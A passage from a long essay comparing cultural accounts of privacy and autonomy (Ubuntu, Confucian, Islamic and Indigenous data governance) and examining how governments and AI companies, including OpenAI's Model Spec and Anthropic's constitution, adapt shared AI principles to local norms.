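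Consent is the weakest part of the individual account. Ugar points out in *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction* that companies hide their intentions in long legal terms, and that humanitarian organisations pass people's data to third parties without asking them again. A company can also remove the names from the data and sell the rest. The people whose data it was may all have clicked "agree" without knowing where it would go.

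### Three accounts of privacy from Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African moral idea often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, argues that the harms of automated decision-making are violations of this relational personhood. Authors who apply the idea to privacy have reached at least three different conclusions.

While South Africa was drafting a data protection law, Olinger and two co-authors looked for discussion of privacy in the literature on Ubuntu. They found none, so they inferred what Ubuntu would imply. If people get their identity from the group, and its welfare comes before theirs, the group will accept an individual right only if the right serves everyone. Personal privacy is hard to defend in that way, so the researchers expect people to see it as "secrecy" and to suspect that anyone who insists on it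 is hiding something. Consent to important decisions involves family, clan and community.

Silence about privacy is weak evidence that a community doesn't value it, and the same article contains evidence against that conclusion. In rural KwaZulu-Natal, people who had prospered in city jobs kept quiet about their success because their neighbours envied them. Olinger and colleagues treat this as an unusual case, but these villagers wanted privacy from their own community.

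Jimoh argues that communal life restricts autonomy but leaves privacy largely intact. A medical researcher in KwaZulu-Natal described needing permission from a child's grandmother and father before she could talk to the mother. The mother could not decide alone whether to take part, but she could still have kept parts of her life from her relatives. As evidence that privacy existed before colonial rule, Jimoh cites Yoruba compounds in Nigeria, where walls separated families' rooms, and the Amhara of Ethiopia, among whom even relatives did not enter a home unannounced. The walls could have had other purposes, so the Amhara custom is the better evidence. The distinction between autonomy and privacy matters for the shared phone because a family might expect the grandmother to approve the daughter's use of the chatbot but not let the grandmother read the messages.

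Ugar moves the duties to whoever collects the data. He argues that data represents a person, so selling it treats that person as an object. On his view, the sale is wrong even if the name is removed or the person consents. He proposes care, human dignity and beneficence as principles for companies, in place of privacy and autonomy. His premise that data represents a person seems too strong, since a count of how many people asked about malaria hardly represents any of them. But his account covers trade in data, which the argument about family secrets leaves out. Reviglio and Alunge (2020), in *I Am Datafied Because We Are Datafied*, instead use Ubuntu to strengthen the case for group privacy.

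### Confucian roles and family discretion

In Confucian ethics, people's duties come from their roles, such as parent, child, ruler or friend. Ess and Fossheim argue in *Personal Data* that for people who traditionally understand themselves through relationships, individual privacy is purely negative, and becomes a positive right only for the modern autonomous individual. Chinese vocabulary gives this some support, since the classical word *si*, "private", often meant selfish. The modern Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, combines *si* with *yin*, "to hide", which has better connotations.

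The best-known defence of hiding comes from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. A governor boasts of a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that this is what it means to be upright. On that argument, the son owes his father silence, but a stranger who saw the theft does not. A breach occurs when someone whose role requires discretion discloses what they know. Consent matters less, because the son's duty comes from being a son. A health chatbot that had taken on something like a family role could perhaps tell the grandmother's son that she was drinking, but not her insurer.

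*Privacy, Intimacy and Confucianism in AI and Technology Ethics* discusses both *yin* and *si*. It argues that we must understand intimacy before we can choose between privacy as control over information and privacy as limited access. It also challenges the supposed division between East and West. In *Relational privacy*, Ma likewise finds common ground between Confucian and feminist ideas of autonomy. Both works are hard to reconcile with the claim that a relational self has no positive use for privacy.

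Confucians and their critics still disagree about whether a son should conceal his father's theft of a sheep, as Confucius says in the *Analects*. The Chinese philosopher Liu Qingping has argued that putting family loyalty above justice encourages corruption. Societies that share a moral inheritance can also differ in practice. In *Dissolution of the Self*, Rošker (2023) finds that digital technology affects privacy and intimacy differently in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

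### Islamic limits on prying

The theologian Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, discussed privacy in his account of when Muslims should step in to stop wrongdoing. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, he argued that they may do so only if the wrong is apparent without spying. Someone who hears forbidden music from the street may act, but nobody may listen at a wall for it, sniff for wine or question the neighbours.

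Al-Ghazali supports this with a story about the caliph Umar, who climbed over a wall and caught a man sinning. The man answered that he had disobeyed God once but Umar had done so three times, by spying, by not using the door and by entering without permission. Umar left him alone on condition that he repented.

In Islamic ethics, intruding on someone's privacy wrongs that person and also wrongs God, because it breaks a command. The search is wrong even if it uncovers a real sin. Consent takes the form of permission to enter, which even relatives need. According to the Qur'an, young children must ask before coming in at three times of day when adults may be undressed, and must always ask once they have grown up. A mother would therefore have trouble defending a search of her daughter's messages for misconduct, although applying a rule about rooms to phones takes a further step. By a similar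 analogy, software that infers from someone's questions that he drinks is doing something close to sniffing at his door for alcohol.

Al-Ghazali protects people who conceal their sins, which is narrower than a right to live as one likes. He does not protect the same sin when it is committed in public, so he would offer little protection to someone who posts about it online. Another jurist, al-Mawardi, allowed officials to investigate when a trustworthy person reported that an irreversible wrong, such as a murder, was about to happen.

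Modern writers on AI often start from something other than the older Islamic rule against prying. *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022), by Amana Raquib and colleagues, draws on the higher objectives of Islamic law, which al-Ghazali listed as protecting religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Privacy isn't on that list, so anyone who uses it has to derive privacy from something else, and a government could cite the protection of life to justify surveillance. The list therefore protects privacy much less firmly than the rule against prying does.

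### Indigenous authority over data

The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance give the claim to a people. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published them in 2019. The letters stand for:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they have the right to govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge.
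- Responsibility: those who work with the data must show how they use it to support the people it comes from.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage, including future uses.

The alliance intended CARE to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of recorded folk tales could meet every FAIR requirement and still breach CARE if the people who told the tales had no say in who reused them. Making the recordings anonymous wouldn't fix this. Signed consent forms from each storyteller wouldn't be enough either, because their people's own institutions also have to agree.

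CARE rests on Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves, which the United Nations recognised in a 2007 declaration. Ubuntu and Confucian arguments usually depend on a theory of what a person is, but CARE does not. A member of an Indigenous nation can be individualistic and still think the nation should control its data, much as Norwegians may think Norway should control its oil.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that serves five *iwi*, or tribes, has put similar ideas into practice. It had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018, it held a competition in which people read Māori sentences aloud on a website. About 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used this speech to train a speech recognition model with about 86% accuracy.

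Te Hiku's leaders, including Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, decided against releasing the recordings openly, which would have helped other researchers, and against selling them, though companies were interested. They wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under it, Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it and judges each request by whether it benefits Māori. The people recorded still chose individually whether to take part, so the licence added collective control to personal consent.

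The community got working language tools and kept control of the recordings it had gathered, but it could not control other recordings of Māori speech. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours that the company classed as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that outsiders were once again taking the language without asking. A licence binds only people who need the licensed copy, so community control on a larger scale would need either law or restraint by developers.

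Most of the more recent proposals are for that wider authority. The United Nations made AI the theme of its 2025 International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples. Miole and Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, call for Indigenous peoples to have authority over how AI systems use their data, languages, knowledge and cultural materials. They want governments to treat Indigenous peoples as rights-holders who help create AI, not just as data points. Researchers have also proposed a framework for turning Indigenous values into practical requirements for individual AI projects, according to Eco-Business' *AI should draw on Indigenous values to tackle environmental challenges*. Any such scheme has to establish who speaks for a people. This was easier for Te Hiku than for most, because it already worked for particular *iwi*. A developer who wants permission to use a language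 with speakers in six countries may find no organization that can grant it.

### Two breaches compared

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to particular acts. The table applies them to a mother who reads the messages her daughter sent to a chatbot, and to a company that sells the family's records after removing the names. Neither example appears in the accounts, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

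| Account | The mother reads the messages | The company sells the records |
|---|---|---|
| Neethling's definition | Breach, if the daughter showed that she wanted them private | Probably no breach, if nobody can identify the family |
| Ubuntu, according to Olinger and colleagues | The daughter has little ground for complaint | Depends on the community's welfare |
| Ubuntu, according to Ugar | Little guidance | Breach, even with consent |
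| *Analects* | Probably no breach if she keeps them in the family | Little guidance, unless the company has a duty of discretion |
| Al-Ghazali | Breach, if she was looking for wrongdoing | Little guidance, unless someone is trying to uncover what the family hid |
| CARE, if the family is Indigenous | Little guidance | Breach, unless their people's institutions agreed |

Some of these accounts of privacy are mainly about relatives and neighbours, and others about companies and states, so ranking cultures by how much they value privacy is misleading.

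### Autonomy in African and Confucian thought

Autonomy changes in a similar way. For Kant, people realise themselves by making moral decisions independently. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, describes two African alternatives. In one, which he attributes to Ifeanyi Menkiti among others, someone becomes fully a person through relationships. In the other, which Thaddeus Metz developed and Segun prefers, harmonious relationships are good in themselves, and people have dignity because they are capable of them.

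Suppose the grandmother freely chooses to be cared for by a robot instead of by her children. A Kantian would mainly ask whether the choice was really hers. On the first African view, her children may still lose something, because caring for her was part of how they became full persons. The second view leaves more room for her individual rights. Segun suggests that, on this view, a care robot could also belong to the moral community, since people can show solidarity towards it.

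Sta. Maria (2025), in *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life*, applies Confucian ideas to mindfulness apps. These apps can imply that stressed people have failed to cope, even when their working conditions cause the stress, and so make each user solely responsible for feeling better. He suggests features that help users work with others to change their surroundings. A designer might respect autonomy by letting users turn reminders off, but a designer following Sta. Maria would also ask whether the app leaves users to deal with a shared problem alone.

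### A Ga reading of AI4People

In 2018, a group of mostly European experts called AI4People condensed several sets of AI principles into five: beneficence, non-maleficence, justice, explicability and autonomy. In *AI4people*, Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024) compared these principles one by one with a prayer of the Ga, a people who live mainly in and around Accra, the capital of Ghana. Ga families recite the prayer when they first bring a newborn out into the yard, and the researchers treat bringing AI into society as a similar introduction.

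| Principle | A line they cite | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | "may we find water when we sink a well" | AI should reduce drudgery and benefit everyone |
| Non-maleficence | "may it respect the world" | Respect extends beyond kin to all humanity |
| Justice | "may our circle be intact" | Just institutions need social cohesion and the contributions of both men and women |
| Explicability | "strike, strike, strike, may there be peace" | Agreement keeps outcomes transparent and unbiased |
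| Autonomy | "may our circle be intact" | People decide jointly or ask their kinsmen for guidance |

The first four principles have counterparts in the prayer, and the researchers report a high degree of overlap. The prayer also adds to these principles. The line "may it work for us to enjoy" implies that the newcomer owes work to the community, which is a stronger demand than doing no harm. Justice partly means holding people together, so an accurate and unbiased lending system might still fail if it set neighbours against each other. Autonomy doesn't fit, because AI4People gives individuals the right to make decisions for themselves, while Ammah and colleagues describe Ga decisions as joint. They warn that adopting the framework without scrutiny could cause moral harm.

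The overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers started with the five principles and looked for lines to match. A prayer for peace, water, long life and descendants can match nearly any list of good things. The link between "strike, strike, strike" and transparency is especially loose. The researchers also use the line about kinsmen for three principles. In the full prayer, the kinsmen provide for the child's needs, but when discussing explicability and autonomy, the researchers write "our needs" and treat the kinsmen as authority figures. The conflict over autonomy is more informative, because they found it even with a method that can match almost anything. Even so, the evidence is a ritual text and earlier writing about it. Ammah and colleagues did not ask any Ga people how they would want a loan decision or diagnosis explained.

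### Can a few texts speak for a population?

Work of this kind is often criticised for attributing the views of a few philosophers to millions of people. In *A Person Is a Person through Other Persons*, Makulilo (2016) argued that privacy in Africa is mainly a Western import, because traditional African society was communal. The legal scholar Kinfe Yilma accused him of generalising from Ubuntu, a mostly southern African notion, to 54 diverse countries. The same criticism could be made of Ammah and colleagues, who place Ubuntu at the centre of Ga ethics.

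Jimoh replies that other African peoples have the same idea under other names, such as *omolúwàbí* among the Yoruba. But he also cites a history of the term that found at least 32 words used to describe Ubuntu since 1846. An idea that broad will have equivalents almost anywhere. Jimoh accepts that everything in Ubuntu except the emphasis on community is also found outside Africa.

Segun is more careful about scope. He limits "African ethics" to English-language work from western, southern and eastern Africa, and warns that people too often present African ideas as homogeneous. He argues that relational ethics can be characteristically African even if it is found elsewhere, just as American football is characteristically American although other countries play it. This is a fair defence of the label, but a designer can't infer from it what a particular family in Accra wants.

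The objection is most serious for people with little power in their own communities. Olinger and colleagues' account of Ubuntu includes the authority of elders over the young and of parents over children, so an appeal to tradition could settle the phone dispute against the daughter before anyone has asked her what she thinks. African feminists have raised this problem themselves. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes work from the same year by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu and point out that the mines and electronic waste sites behind AI often displace or harm women farmers and carers. They rework Ubuntu without abandoning it, which is also a reply to the charge that traditions are fixed.

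Philosophers can also answer that they are proposing what people should do, without claiming that everyone around them already agrees. They use Kant, for example, without first surveying Germans. Ugar argues this way, defending Metz's version of Ubuntu while reporting African critics such as Polycarp Ikuenobe, who thinks that people partly earn their dignity through conduct. If Ikuenobe is right, a company might owe less to a user who behaves badly. This is a good reply, but philosophers who rely on it give up any claim to describe what a population believes, and many authors want to describe that as well as propose what people should do.

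Even a proposal to apply a moral tradition to AI has to show which decision the tradition would change. Afrika Techno Policy complains that many articles list the harms of AI, introduce Ubuntu as a remedy and stop there. For example, *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) says that Ubuntu's focus on the community "will guarantee" that developers consider everyone's needs. A moral idea can't guarantee that unless someone has the power to enforce it.

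### Evidence that a tradition affects behaviour

Olinger and colleagues predicted that EU rules would influence South Africa's privacy law more than Ubuntu would, because the country needed to exchange data with Europe. The law parliament later passed, in 2013, largely follows the European model, and adults consent for themselves. Trade seems to have shaped the law more than Ubuntu did, although the law may not reflect what happens at home.

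To find out what happens at home, researchers could measure how strongly each person holds relational beliefs, instead of inferring it from nationality. They could then give families enough phones to rule out poverty as the reason for sharing, and a chatbot that made separate and shared records equally easy. Over several months, they could track which kind the families chose. If families with strong relational beliefs shared records more than neighbours with similar incomes but weaker relational beliefs, that would be evidence of the tradition's influence. The researchers would also need to interview the daughter alone, since a shared record might reflect her own beliefs or only her parents' authority.

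Te Hiku offers a different kind of evidence, because its leaders gave guardianship as their reason and turned down other options. Their decision could also be explained by caution about what they gave away after losing land to outsiders. If a company offered Te Hiku good money and enforceable safeguards, a group concerned only with exploitation might sell, while one that saw itself as a guardian would still have reason to refuse.

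## How do governments and AI companies turn shared principles into local rules?

Te Hiku's leaders wrote a licence for recordings that their own community had made. Most people instead get their AI rules from a ministry that has endorsed an international text or from the company that built the chatbot they use. The ministry or company has to turn a general principle into instructions for one place and decide what may change in the process. Scholars of international politics and human rights studied this kind of work long before anyone wrote principles for AI.

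### Who does the translating

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group expects its members to follow. The political scientist Amitav Acharya asked why some international norms gain acceptance in a region while others fail, and he explains the difference mainly by what local officials, scholars and campaigners do. They remove the parts of a foreign idea that clash with local beliefs and attach the rest to a norm they already have. Acharya calls this process localization and its two main operations pruning and grafting.

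His main examples come from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. European governments had developed the idea of "common security", under which rivals make each other safer by talking and sharing information. Research institutes in Southeast Asia adopted the idea without its formal mechanisms and presented it as an extension of ASEAN's habit of quiet consultation. Governments accepted that version and launched a regional security forum in 1994. Four years later, Thailand's foreign minister proposed that members should openly discuss each other's internal affairs when these caused trouble across borders. The proposal conflicted with ASEAN's rule against interfering with neighbours, and its supporters had no local norm to link it to, so most members rejected it.

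Acharya also argued that leaders adopt a foreign norm more readily when it strengthens institutions they already run. If he is right, a ministry will more readily accept the principle that AI should serve development than a demand to publish how its own welfare algorithm works. The parts of a principle that officials leave out may then reflect their own interests, and an observer who attributes the resulting rules to the country's culture will be misled.

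The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how campaigners against violence towards women used international human rights law in India, China, Fiji, Hong Kong and the United States. She was interested in intermediaries, such as local activists and lawyers, who know both the terms the United Nations uses and the terms villagers use. They tell new stories, adjust programmes to the institutions and money available locally, and sometimes change who a programme is for. Her range of adaptations runs from replication, where only the presentation of the imported model changes, to hybrids such as the *nari adalat*, women's courts in India where local women with no formal legal power settle family disputes by combining state law, pressure from neighbours and talk of rights.

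Merry found that the core ideas of autonomy, equality and bodily safety usually survived even in the hybrids. She thought they had to, because a right that fits better with what people already think is easier for them to accept but brings less change. The Saudi service that texted guardians about women's movements fitted local practice very well without challenging any of it.

Acharya and Merry were explaining different things, so they don't contradict each other, but their work gives designers different advice. Acharya's suggests looking for a local norm to attach a principle to, and Merry's suggests checking afterwards whether the principle can still inconvenience anyone in power. For the family that shares a phone, a health ministry might present the chatbot's privacy rules as a matter of family honour, which would probably help the parents accept them. Merry's check would then be whether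 the daughter can still keep a message to herself.

### UNESCO's country assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation left the 193 states that adopted it to work out policy for themselves. In 2023 UNESCO published the Readiness Assessment Methodology to help them. A government that wants an assessment works with UNESCO to set up a national team, which normally includes ministries, universities, companies and civil society. An independent expert or research institute then works through a long questionnaire, using laws, statistics and interviews. The questions cover law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. The team discusses the findings in consultations, and the expert writes a country report with recommendations. By mid-2025, around 70 countries had started or finished an assessment.

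The national team and the expert are the people in the middle whom Merry described. They have more freedom over the recommendations than over the questions, which are largely the same everywhere. In later work on global indicators, Merry warned that whoever designs a questionnaire decides in advance what counts, often based on data that rich countries happen to collect. The section of UNESCO's questionnaire on society and culture covers topics such as inclusion, public trust, health, heritage and languages. It can show that a country has no policy on AI in its minority languages, but it is much less suited to showing that people there understand privacy as belonging to a household.

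Chile was the first country to complete the process. In 2024, after its assessment, the government revised the governance and ethics part of its national AI policy, and that May it sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presents this as a result of the assessment. The timing fits, but Chile had had a national AI policy since 2021 and would probably have revised it anyway. The bill sorts uses of AI by level of risk and bans the riskiest, much as the EU's AI Act does. So an assessment meant to fit global principles to Chile was followed by a bill with a largely European structure. This resembles what happened with South Africa's data protection law, and it is closer to what Merry calls replication than to her hybrids. It may be sensible for a country that trades with Europe and has a legal system of European origin.

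### A regional guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. They resemble the principles in the 84 documents covered by the best-known review. Most of the guide is about how companies should apply them. Under the guide, companies should set up internal oversight, decide how much a human should be involved in each decision, manage data and models carefully, and communicate with the people affected. These four parts come almost directly from a framework Singapore first published in 2019.

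The ministers did not include a list of banned uses in the guide, which companies follow voluntarily. In October 2023, Reuters reported that the draft included a request for companies to consider cultural differences between countries, and that EU officials had been encouraging Asian governments to adopt stricter rules closer to the EU's. ASEAN's members range from Singapore to Laos and from an absolute monarchy to several electoral democracies. A binding rule on facial recognition, for example, would have required them to judge one another's policing.

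Acharya found a similar pattern in the same organisation thirty years earlier. Local actors kept the vocabulary of the international norm, cut back the enforcement and fitted the rest to their habit of voluntary cooperation. That habit reflects what governments prefer, and adapting the principles to it did not require asking Indonesians or Vietnamese what they think fairness means. The guide's seven principles are the same in both countries, and almost all the adaptation is in how binding they are.

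Speakers at UNESCO's forum in Riyadh in September 2026 called for a similar approach, in which countries share common principles but fit their policies to national priorities and cultures. Few governments would object, because each could decide for itself what fits. A country's priorities and culture can also conflict, as they did for the Saudi women who protested against the guardian service.

### What OpenAI lets localization change

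Companies can adapt principles more directly than ministries, because they can change how a model answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set out its policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). It states that only a few countries can build the most capable models themselves, and that the others want to adapt an existing one to their languages, laws and norms. The company was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that included the local curriculum and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

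OpenAI uses "localization" in almost the opposite sense to Acharya, who uses it to mean that local people decide what to keep of a foreign idea. OpenAI, the foreign supplier, decides in advance what local partners may change. The February policy allows localization to affect language and tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". For example, Estonian and American pupils could get explanations of the Second World War in different languages and suited to different syllabuses, but the facts should be the same.

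The underlying rule is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each instruction in it has a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. In the October 2025 version, localization may not override anything above the lowest level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

| Level | What it contains | What normally overrides it | Can localization override it? |
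|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules, mostly prohibitions | Nothing in a conversation | Only to comply with law |
| System | OpenAI's rules for particular products or users, such as teenagers | Root rules | Only to comply with law |
| Developer | Defaults for people who build apps | An explicit instruction from the developer | Only to comply with law |
| User | Defaults for people who use the model | An explicit instruction from the user or developer | Only to comply with law |
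| Guideline | Weak defaults, such as not swearing | Hints in the context | Yes |

The restriction in the fourth row protects users. A user can switch off a user-level default with one sentence, but a localized version for a whole country is not allowed to change it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a one-sided speech in favour of a tax has chosen to hear one side. If an education ministry could make one-sidedness the default, nobody in the classroom would have chosen it.

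OpenAI places what it calls red-line principles above these rules. They forbid using its models for persecution, for mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life, and they apply to every deployment, including those arranged with governments. The limit on localization is narrower, covering only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The company encourages outside developers and administrators of ChatGPT subscriptions for organisations to respect the limit too, but doesn't require it.

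Under that distinction, a health ministry that built the family's chatbot on OpenAI's technology and ran it as its own app would have to obey the red lines, the root rules and OpenAI's usage policies, but not the rule about localization. The Estonian pilot, OpenAI's own leading example, is part of ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities subscribe to as institutions. It isn't clear that the rule, as worded in October 2025, covers even this pilot.

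### The exception for law

The exception is broad. It doesn't distinguish a data protection statute from a censorship order, or a law passed by an elected parliament from a decree. If a country prohibited giving unmarried teenagers information about contraception, OpenAI could have ChatGPT withhold it there, even if a principle above guideline level would otherwise favour answering.

Two things restrain it. The red-line principles have no exception for law, so a statute should not be able to make ChatGPT help identify members of a persecuted minority. OpenAI has also promised to say in the response what type of information was removed and why, though not the information itself, and to identify anything added. The daughter would learn that information about contraception had been removed because of the law and could look elsewhere, whereas an ordinary blocked answer might have led her to think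 there was nothing to know.

The harder cases lie between those two. Obeying a law against insulting the head of state would shrink political debate without amounting to mass surveillance or persecution. The company would have to judge whether this "erodes" civic participation while it was negotiating for access to the market. It has also committed to people having easy access to safety-critical information. A girl asking about emergency contraception may well think that this commitment covers her, and the notice telling her what the law has removed would not help her much.

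In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it does not rely more on its models' own moral judgement. It argued that training models to obey or refuse according to the company's view of what is good for society would make it the judge of a very broad range of moral questions. This is a fair worry about a private company. But a rule of deferring to law is also a moral choice. It leaves the same decision to governments, and it suits people best where they had some say in the law.

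### The version of October 2026

OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. The new text groups its guidance under five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care.

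The rule on localization seems to have survived. In the 2025 text, the limit on localization and its exception appear under the heading of red-line principles, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found those principles unchanged when he compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He also noticed that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private information and not violating "applicable laws". Which laws apply depends on where the user is, so local law is now more prominent in the top level of the document as well as in the exception.

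A new default could matter more for everyday use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should follow relevant social norms and use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. But it should not guess from context that someone wants a slanted answer to a factual question. OpenAI has also removed most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to people's preferences.

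So the company now expects some adaptation to happen inside each conversation, without a ministry or a special national version. This lets the model respond to a particular family instead of a country, but it also gives the model the same problem the doctor in California had with the bus driver. Several people might share an account because they regard health as a family matter, or because they have only one phone. Mowshowitz reports that the new instructions warn against overgeneralizing from a user's history and against giving away private information. Those warnings are right, but they don't settle whose norms apply when the mother and daughter disagree.

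Some choices remain the same everywhere. Since December 2025, the Spec has included principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse to help hide harm and should encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults when there are credible risks. A liberal reader of the kind Neethling defines might find this intrusive, and a reader of Olinger and colleagues might find it too timid. OpenAI has in effect chosen one interpretation of a teenager's privacy for the whole world.

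### Asking a thousand people

OpenAI has also asked the public what its models should do. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a survey of just over 1,000 people. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI used the disagreements to revise it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in more detail and releases data from the study, which covered 19 countries.

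Each participant saw up to 20 requests that an imaginary user might send to a chatbot. The researchers used a model to generate the requests, on subjects where the Spec's principles could plausibly be a matter of opinion, including fairness, political views, erotica and when to express uncertainty. For each request, the participant ranked four possible answers, then rated six criteria, such as "give both sides", from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the data contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

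One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Participants generally wanted a factual answer in a respectful tone. Some wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, or to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. In another request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone.

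To make this usable, the researchers also produced a short version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. For Senegal, the four were a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of the effect on gender equality, and simple analogies. The Islamic context was lost, which is pruning in Acharya's sense, done by averaging. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. A Senegalese reader might think that an account of polygyny without religion leaves out the main thing, but might equally be glad that gender equality stayed in.

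The study can't show whether countries disagreed about such questions, because on average fewer than 17 people rated each request, which is less than one per country. Pooling many requests would help, but only to identify broad tendencies.

In a follow-up study, researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Given two answers, individuals preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The higher-scoring answer also ranked higher in the whole group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences fairly well but an individual's rather poorly, as one would expect if most disagreement is between individuals, which averaging conceals.

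OpenAI says the September 2025 Spec included several improvements based on this public input. However, the company kept its limits on political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for adults until it had done more research and product work. The international survey fed into one global document, so a participant in one country who persuaded OpenAI to change something also changed the answers people get in every other country. This may make the shared principles somewhat less American, but it doesn't adapt them to local cultures.

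### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution instead of a Spec. An early version, from 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other sources, and included instructions to prefer the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. This was an explicit attempt at adaptation, but a crude one, because people outside the West differ from one another about as much as people within it do.

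The much longer constitution of January 2026 relies less on individual rules. It lists pluralism among the values Anthropic hopes Claude will hold, which means trying to act in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, helping people on their own terms, and being wary of making the world less diverse. A short list of prohibitions applies whatever anyone asks, but businesses that use Claude can adjust many of its defaults within limits set by Anthropic. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

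The rule-based approach has one clear advantage for local adaptation, which is that violations are easier to identify. Somebody in Tallinn or Dakar can read that localization may change tone but not facts, and complain if it changes facts. It is much harder to show that a model has failed to be wary of flattening diversity. On the other hand, few rules anticipate a grandmother, two parents and a teenager using one account. A model with good judgement might detect that it is talking to a different person from yesterday and not mention the earlier conversation. Which approach works better is an empirical question that can't be settled by reading the documents, particularly since OpenAI has admitted, according to Newsroom America, that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

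In 2023, Anthropic also consulted the public. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Unlike OpenAI's survey, the project included training a small model on the public's version, but all the participants lived in one country.

### The New Delhi commitments

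Both companies have since promised to look at how their models perform elsewhere. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian government announced two voluntary commitments, which leading AI companies endorsed (Fortune, 2026). One concerns evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*), and the other concerns testing AI systems across languages and cultures. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen (The Asia Group, *The Big Picture*).

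*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment on multilingual testing the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it. The paper also points out that the commitment isn't binding. A company can test a model in Hindi or Yoruba, find that it does badly, and release it anyway. Still, a published poor result is more useful to a health ministry choosing a chatbot than no result.

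Checking a model's grasp of a language is also easier than checking its respect for local norms. A tester can ask Yoruba speakers whether a model understands a question in Yoruba. To check whether it respects Yoruba norms, someone has to say what those norms are, and the walls and compounds that Jimoh cites show how quickly people disagree about that.

### Do models follow local norms?

Two studies from 2024 illustrate how researchers measure this. They tested models that are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but researchers still use the methods.

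In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Yan Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models ten questions from large international surveys of values, on subjects such as trust, religion and respect for authority. They compared the models' answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model to answer as someone born and living in a given country. With the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to those of real people for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories. For the rest, the match stayed the same or got worse.

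This was a large effect for a one-line instruction. However, the models had learned to imitate a country's average survey respondent, and an average is a poor guide to a particular user when most variation lies within countries. A model could score well here by treating every Japanese user as typically Japanese, which is the "trait list" habit that Kleinman criticised.

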